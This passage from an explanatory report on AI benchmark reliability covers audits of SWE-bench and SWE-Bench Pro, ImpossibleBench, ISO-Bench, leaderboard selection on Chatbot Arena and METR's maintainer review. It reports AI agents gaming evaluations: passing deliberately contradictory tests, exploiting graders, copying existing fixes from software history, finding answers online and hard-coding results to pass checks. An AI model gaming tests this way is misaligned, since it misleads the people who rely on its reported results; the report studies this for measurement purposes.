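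Their theory treats the task as picking the best of many replies whose quality is normally distributed. A data set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different replies and gives no information about the quality of any others. The best of 2M normal draws is, on average, no more than about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. The distance from the original model sets another limit. If σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the KL divergence and p the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt, then

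gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The peak should therefore grow very slowly, like the square root of log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The formula also suggests how hard to optimise, because extra pressure can't raise the limit once K passes roughly log(pM), and the earlier experiments suggest that it may lower the true score.

The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peaks, and it held when random noise reversed a third of the preference labels. A curve based on log M, without the square root, did nearly as well for the smallest proxy and slightly better with noisy labels, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed pool of replies instead of doing actual training. They propose testing human preferences and real training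 next.

### New questions for old tests

Benchmark scores can also become inflated, because thousands of researchers tune their systems to the same public test. An experimenter can measure the inflation by building a new test with the original procedure and running the same systems on it.

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. The better models also lost less accuracy, whereas they would be expected to lose more if they had led only by adapting to the old test. It is more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote GSM1k, a set of new school arithmetic problems modelled on the popular benchmark GSM8K. Some families of models did clearly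 worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets.

In library cataloguing, *SHELF* (2026) uses an artificial collection of records to test embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare documents. Its designers checked whether it ranks 24 models in the same order as two collections of real texts. Before running most of the comparisons, they decided that the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, had to reach 0.6 against both real collections in at least three of four versions of the task. All four versions passed, though the two real collections agreed more closely with each other, at 0.958. The field is narrow, and the four versions share the same models and much of the same data, so they provide less evidence than four independent tests would.

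### Ranking as what benchmarks do well

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt uses results like these to defend benchmarks in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts most of the usual criticisms but argues that benchmarks worked anyway because model rankings often carry over from one data set to another. Accuracy figures rarely do, even when the data sets are similar. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a data set of noisy web material that matches ImageNet only in size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

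If Hardt is right, a score of 85% is weak evidence that a system will succeed 85% of the time in use, but fairly good evidence that it will beat a system that scored 70%. Consistent with this, an AI judge ranked systems correctly on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. A ranking is enough for a researcher choosing which design to develop further. The broadband company could use one to choose between two suppliers, but not to decide whether either agent is good enough to answer customers unsupervised. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo makes the same distinction between guiding progress and certifying that a system is ready.

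Most of Hardt's best evidence comes from models that researchers trained on known data for one task, and he says that language models have weakened the argument. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, so one model's training data may include far more material resembling the test than another's. That model can then rank higher just because it is better prepared. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) shows the effect on GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of mathematical word problems. Models ranked differently on the two tests when used as supplied, but much more consistently after equivalent preparation.

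Hardt recommends this kind of equal preparation, by training every model on the same task data before the test. That makes sense for comparing underlying models, but a buyer who will use a model as sold needs to know how it performs without the extra training, and the resulting ranking may not show that.

Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a different problem. Hardt compares it to an election in which each task is a voter, and every way of combining the votes has flaws. On popular benchmarks of this kind, adding weak models can change the order of the strongest ones. Grading with AI judges is also unreliable because they favour their own output, and statistical corrections using a few human labels give only limited help. Hardt reports that when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels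 would.

### Speed-ups from the wrong place

A second measure can also check how a system earned its score. In *ISO-Bench*, Nangia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 54 tasks from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. In each task, the agent received a description of a bottleneck and had to make the software faster. An agent achieved "hard success" if its version was faster than a human expert's or within 5% of it. "True success" also required an AI judge to find that the agent had worked on the right bottleneck.

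The agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI and a modified TRAE-Agent, which ran once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and once with GPT-5.

| Agent | vLLM, hard success | vLLM, true success | SGLang, hard success | SGLang, true success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 56.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Codex CLI | 33.3% | 20.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| TRAE (Sonnet) | 33.3% | 28.2% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| TRAE (GPT-5) | 20.5% | 17.9% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

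The largest drop is Claude Code's on SGLang, from 46.7% to 26.7%. There are only 15 SGLang tasks, so this is a fall from seven successes to four, and the exact size of the drop is not very informative. The other three agents' scores did not drop on SGLang, but all four agents' scores dropped on the 39 vLLM tasks.

The stricter measure never reverses the order of two agents on the same program, although it does separate two that had tied. Changing the program affects the ranking far more. Claude Code is first on vLLM and last on SGLang by either measure, so a ranking from one program would have been a poor guide to the other. Claude Code and TRAE (Sonnet) get very different results with the same underlying model, so a ranking of models alone would have missed much of the difference between agents.

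A speed-up in the wrong place may still be useful to an operator who wants faster software and doesn't care which part the agent improved. In one case, though, Nangia and colleagues showed that the gain was false without relying on the AI judge. TRAE (Sonnet) matched the human expert's speed, but the language model running on the altered software fell from 32% accuracy to 0%. For the other cases, the evidence comes from a single AI judge whose verdicts nobody had compared with human ones.

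### Tests that no honest answer can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the need for a judge by taking programming tasks from two benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions and to stop and report any faulty test. A program that follows the instructions fails the changed tests, so any pass is a violation and the ideal score is zero.

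In "one-off" tasks, one test expects a wrong value. In "conflicting" tasks, an added test contradicts an existing one. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairs to real software. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are smaller and self-contained. More capable models generally passed more of the SWE-bench tasks, but the newer Claude models passed fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

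Violation rates depend heavily on the prompt and on what the agent is allowed to do and see. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest one. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, the same kind of change lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the attempt by flagging the task for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero but worsened results on the ordinary tasks.

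Zhong and colleagues also found that letting agents try again after a failed test slightly increased both real and false success. Averaged over all the models, repeated attempts raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the violation rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

The altered tasks can't be passed honestly, whereas a capable agent can pass most ordinary tasks by doing the work. A violation rate of 76% on the altered tasks therefore doesn't mean that 76% of the agent's passes on ordinary tasks are false.

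Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) studied newer models on ordinary tasks in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They used AI judges to review successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, and measure the share of passed tasks on which an agent had deliberately exploited the evaluation. That share was 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1, and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Settings such as access to the network and to the software's history differed between models, so the comparison is not controlled. Still, the drops are large enough to make the 2025 rates a poor guide to the latest models.

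Some of the impossible tasks were faulty. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to write the altered tests, then checked that both the original human repair and an empty repair failed them. A test file that doesn't run would also satisfy that check. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, excluded 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because their altered test files were broken. An agent willing to ignore its instructions could still fail such a task, which would make its violation rate look too low.

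### When the reserved measure is wrong

The gold model can also be wrong. From 30,000 replies to the riddle, the proxy selected one about a pothole that "allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model scored that reply at 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", at 0.48, so the experiment counted the wrong answer as the better one.

Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a proxy and the gold model, but not the additional gap between the gold model and people's judgements. They list this as their main limitation. They also note that reward models may resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxies share a weakness, such as scoring confident prose too highly, optimisation can exploit it and raise both scores. The later experiments have the same limitation, with GPT-4 or a 70-billion-parameter model as the second measure.

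Human ratings would remove that error but cost much more, and they are also a proxy. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

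## Audits of benchmarks, graders and leaderboards

Few public benchmarks come with a second measure to check scores against, so anyone who doubts a score has to examine the test itself. In an audit, experts read the instructions given to the AI system, work out what a good answer would look like, and check whether the grader would accept it and reject a bad one. Many auditors also read transcripts, because the total score doesn't show whether a system solved a task or found the answer somewhere. AI agents now do part of this work, but careful reading is still slow, so auditors usually examine a sample of tasks. How they choose the sample affects which faults they find.

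### How SWE-bench marks a repair

Several teams have audited the SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks. Each task is drawn from GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and includes a user's report of a problem, the software as it was before the repair, and the repair that the maintainers accepted. The AI system gets only the report and the old software. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the system has never seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old software and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second group already passed and should still pass. The attempt fails if any test fails.

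The programmers who made the original repair usually wrote the first group to check that repair, so a different repair can solve the user's problem and still fail.

Many tasks in the original SWE-bench, from 2023, had this fault. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this smaller set as a more reliable test.

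Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were still faulty. The five best submissions on the leaderboard had all failed 85 tasks. Brand and Denain read 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to the roughly 80 tasks that no model had solved gives 28 faulty tasks, or about 6% of the benchmark. Also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved raises the estimate to 10%.

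### The first OpenAI audit

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. It published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

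The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks (about 82). In 35.5% (49 tasks), the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working fixes. In 18.8% (26 tasks), the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% (7 tasks) had various other faults.

One of the tasks with overly demanding tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user had asked for its diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The maintainers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the user's report never mentions. A correct solution without a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check its behavior.

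In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the original fix addressed three separate problems in one function. The task description covers only one of them but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed the tests.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate. Brand and Denain applied what they considered strict criteria, but they read far fewer tasks than OpenAI, which had at least six engineers review each task it audited. Even 16% could be too low, because it includes no faults from the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit.

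Both audits also started from tasks that models failed. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject good work, but it seldom finds tests that accept bad work, because those produce passes. Brand and Denain warned that Verified scores might be overstated for this reason. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the Verified tasks without a correct repair. The same line of research found that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places were wrong.

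### Answers the models had already seen

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter may have been introduced around Django 4.1, and it added one.

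To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns per task to draw them out, and it varied its approach between turns. One AI judge rated how much each model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's identifying number, Gemini produced text from the description and the original fix, including the exact line numbers. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

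These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much this raised their scores. The two faults also make each other worse, because a test that accepts only one way of writing a fix favors a model that remembers the original over an equally good one that doesn't. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it, and stopped reporting Verified scores.

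### The replacement and its audit

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 1,865 longer and more realistic problems built at Scale AI (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's tests had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete repair.

The next day a programmer posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly sampled SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The programmer, who used Claude for the analysis, reported that many of the tests were too lenient. For example, one task for the forum software NodeBB requires that people be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. A few tests had the opposite fault and rejected correct solutions. The developers of the program flipt had made the condition "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one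 of". They later corrected this, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the correction, so an agent that does the task properly fails.

Scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then did its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the software then ran tests and studied how attempts at these tasks had failed. A researcher read the agents' summaries and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

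OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of implementation that the instructions don't specify.
- Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete repair can pass.
- Misleading instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

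The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of the last type from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, where the instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI named no substitute and called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks for the purpose.

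Only low-coverage tests produce false passes. The engineers chose low-coverage tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in only 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two groups. Lenient tests were much more common in the random sample. OpenAI's filter may explain the difference, since nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks it skipped.

A score of 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks, is hard to reconcile with these figures. The agents found about 170 tasks with faults that reject good work, which leaves 561 without them. The best model must therefore have passed at least 26 of the faulty tasks, or at least 36 by the engineers' count, though these should have been very difficult to pass by following the instructions. A model could do this by guessing what the maintainers had chosen or by finding their fix.

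The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June because models had copied solutions from the recorded history of the software, according to The Decoder. *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026), a post by the software company Hyrax, reports that Naman Jain of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited 731 transcripts and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved an existing fix in 63% of the tasks it passed. This account is second-hand, but the figure is close to those that Luo and colleagues reported for other models of that period. When Cursor deleted the history and cut off the internet, the model's score fell by 14 points. The model had been among the top scorers, so this small a fall suggests that it could have solved many of the tasks it looked up.

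Replacing SWE-Bench Pro with another test also changed the ranking. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. After the change, its overall score rose from 65 to 76 and it overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Hardt's defence of benchmarks depends on rankings staying stable when the test changes, but here replacing one compromised test reversed the order of two leading products.

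### Faults in other agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned this kind of inspection into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an agent if and only if the agent completed the task. The pylint task lacks outcome validity because its tests reject working repairs.

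The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. When the researchers found a fault, they ran experiments to measure its effect.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some tasks are impossible on purpose, and leaving everything unchanged counts as success | An agent that does nothing passes 38% |
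| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
| WebArena | Loose text matching, and an AI judge that nobody had checked | Performance overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score understated by 28 points |

The idle agent scores 38% on τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark with the airline loophole, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%. An agent that reads the airline's rules and correctly refuses to change a non-refundable ticket deserves to pass the same tasks, so the idle agent's result doesn't mean that 38 points of every agent's score are false. But the grader gives the same pass to an agent that does nothing. Benchmark developers can easily discover this before publication by running an idle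 agent.

Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of the jobs, because the benchmark didn't fully separate agents from its grading material. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at Berkeley got perfect or near-perfect scores on seven of eight agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

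Results like these show what a determined agent could do, but auditors have to read transcripts to learn what ordinary agents do. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. They then used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for specific behaviours. They checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand, which exposes false alarms but not cases the search missed.

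The audit found eight cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online. On two science benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote plausible-looking results straight into their code to pass the tests.

The transcripts also suggested that some scores were too low. In roughly 40% of failed attempts, the agent hit at least one obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those agents would have failed anyway. AssistantBench's instructions required agents to return a blank if they couldn't find the answer, but the instructions in the software running them required an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some agents therefore explained why they were not answering, and the grader marked the explanation wrong.

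Kapoor and colleagues point out that failures with the same score can do very different amounts of harm. An agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's credit card details. In flight-booking tasks, agents sometimes paid with the wrong card. An airline choosing between two agents with equal scores would care about this difference.

The search also exposed a mistake in their own study. A ready-made agent supplied with τ-bench contained examples from the benchmark. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

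### The same test with a different set-up

Even a benchmark with sound tasks and a sound grader can give the same model different scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* attributes this to choices that evaluators seldom report in full. For agents, the most important choice is the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold shifts the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. By comparison, the leading score rose 6 points in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

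A downloadable model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI tested several such models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Some hosts cut replies short or returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as failures for this comparison. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and a standard one. Hardware also affects scores. Anthropic found that under a strict memory limit, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

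Some differences in benchmark scores are only chance. Epoch AI tried various prompts and settings with one model on GPQA-Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%, but found no statistically significant difference between the settings. With 198 questions and a true rate of 77%, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23/198), or about 3 points, so a single run can easily fall anywhere in that range.

Benchmark designers rarely report this uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

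### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

Bean and colleagues were mainly concerned with construct validity. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 27% of cases, the designers chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain. This can distort a test in ways that are hard to notice. For example, the American mathematics exam AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it is therefore weak evidence of how well the model handles large numbers.

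These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024. It is good evidence that weak definitions and unrealistic tasks are common, but it can't show how far any particular score is from real performance.

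In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested construct validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the resulting rankings. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in much the same order, and should agree less with benchmarks that measure something else.

Safety benchmarks said to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly on how models ranked. By contrast, benchmarks of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same ability. The rankings on BBQ, a test of social bias scored by accuracy, were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests, so a good BBQ result may partly reflect better reasoning. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. A buyer can't assume that one safety score stands for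 another. Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, however, since two tests may reasonably define "bias" differently.

This kind of audit compares tests with each other. To find out whether the work that passes is good, someone has to inspect it. The research group METR, for example, had software maintainers review AI-written fixes.

### Leaderboards decided by votes

Chatbot Arena has no hidden tests and no fixed set of questions that could leak. A visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for the strength of each opponent. If one model leads another by D points, its expected share of wins against it, leaving ties aside, is

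1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. They found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

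This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, so part of the winner's lead will be luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, correctly replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can keep the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from the noise.

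Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much a developer gains by testing several versions of a model and publishing the best score. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but they report it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how widely the simulated versions vary, and that Singh and colleagues chose this figure arbitrarily. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports LMArena. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the largest of 50 such errors averages 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points. This advantage also shrinks as new visitors vote on the released model.

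New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, although some of that gap may also be luck. LMArena considers this kind of selection a useful way for companies to find their best model. Its usefulness depends on how closely visitors' votes match what users need.

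Companies can also train on what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the experiment provides no evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores have correlated very closely with Arena scores, but that correlation across existing models may not hold for one trained towards the test.

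The Llama 4 release gives more direct evidence about tuning for votes. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for its Maverick model, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the Arena version was not the downloadable one. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The more than 2,000 of the model's contests that LMArena published contained longer, more heavily formatted replies with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena added the version that Meta had released, it came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Voting noise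 is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

LMArena changed its rules after the Llama 4 episode. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it also promised that if a company had tested more than ten models at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. It denied favouritism, saying that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to any company. Willison objected that LMArena's first response had avoided the main issue, which is that companies have a strong incentive to game the leaderboard if they can test dozens of models and publish only the best score. The provisional label corrects for luck, but it would not have exposed the experimental Maverick, because new voters would probably have liked its style as much as the earlier ones did.

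## Expert review of work that scored well

In March 2026 METR published a study of whether *patches*, or proposed code changes, that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified would satisfy *maintainers*, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project. METR recruited four maintainers. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, a documentation generator, and one on pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches from five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

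The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they would an outside contribution, and either accepted it or asked for changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written it. METR made things a little easier for the AI by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, though a good patch normally includes tests. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests.

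METR had tried something similar in 2025 with 18 tasks and one model, but its own staff reviewed the work. The human-written solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

### Allowing for strict reviewers

To measure how often maintainers reject good work, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had once merged (added to their official code). The maintainers accepted 68% of them. Most of the rest came close, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to something they would merge. METR concludes that whether a nearly finished patch is accepted depends partly on the reviewer's taste.

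METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests. Averaged over the five models, METR's figures work out roughly like this:

| Out of 100 attempts | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 56 | 56 |
| Maintainers would merge | 21 | 31 |
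| Gap | 35 | 25 |

METR calculates a gap of 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR says that even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

The adjustment is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR treats the 68% as exact. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55%, which would make the gap about 18 points, to 81%, which would make it about 30. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they do accept some bad ones, the adjusted rate overstates the models' performance. Some maintainers may also have recognised the old human patches, which would make 68% too high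 and the adjusted gap too wide. These uncertainties are far too small to eliminate the gap.

### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs, and some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's standards.

The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what the user had asked. Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would merge barely more of its patches, because many that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

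Maintainers may reject a patch that scored well because its style is poor, since they will have to read and change that code for years. The patch is then a false pass by their standard, but perhaps not by the standard of a company that needs the bug fixed by the afternoon and may not mind ugly code.

METR doesn't think its results show a basic limit on what the models can do. Each agent submitted one patch and couldn't revise it, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR expects better instructions would fix many of the quality problems, but the benchmark score doesn't include the time people would spend writing those instructions and comments. METR suggests that a future study compare how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished patch, including revisions. It also says the gap makes its earlier finding that AI tools slowed down open-source developers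 slightly less surprising.

Weak evidence suggests that the gap has been growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5. Counting only the models that led the field when they were released reduces the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score. Five models are too few to settle whether the gap is growing, and all of them are now old.

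### False passes and false fails on the same benchmark

METR found tests that accept too much, whereas OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found serious faults in 59% of the tasks it examined, mostly tests that reject good work. Each sample was likely to contain the kind of error found in it, because OpenAI started from tasks that its o3 model kept failing, while about 265 of METR's 296 patches had passed.

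METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch on only one task, or 3.7%. That is far lower than OpenAI's audit might lead one to expect. One reason is the small sample, since one task in 27 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 19%. Another is that unfair tests were overrepresented in the tasks OpenAI chose.

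OpenAI's engineers also checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct repair, while METR's maintainers judged individual patches. A test that is unfair to correct repairs can still reject a patch that deserves rejection. If tests reject a patch that works but is badly written, someone who only wants the problem fixed would call that a false fail, but a maintainer who would have rejected the patch anyway would not.

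The average model in METR's study passed 56 of every 100 tasks, but about 25 of those passes were false. If METR's rate of false fails is right, one or two of the 44 failures were good patches, so maintainers would merge about 33 patches in all. OpenAI identified 75 tasks whose tests reject good work, or 15 in every 100. Even on the very generous assumption that the model failed all 15 with patches that maintainers would have merged, the total would be 46, ten below the score. OpenAI didn't audit the whole benchmark, so there may be more unfair tests, but for these models the false passes probably outnumber the false fails by a wide margin.

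When the best score on the leaderboard reached 80.9%, about 19 of every 100 tasks remained unsolved, and unfair tests could account for most of them. This supports OpenAI's view that further gains at the top are a poor measure of skill at repairing software. Contamination may affect METR's figures too. A model that has memorized the maintainers' own fix should do well in their review, so the gap between test scores and maintainers' judgments could be wider on problems that are new to the model.

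### Freelance work judged as a client would judge it

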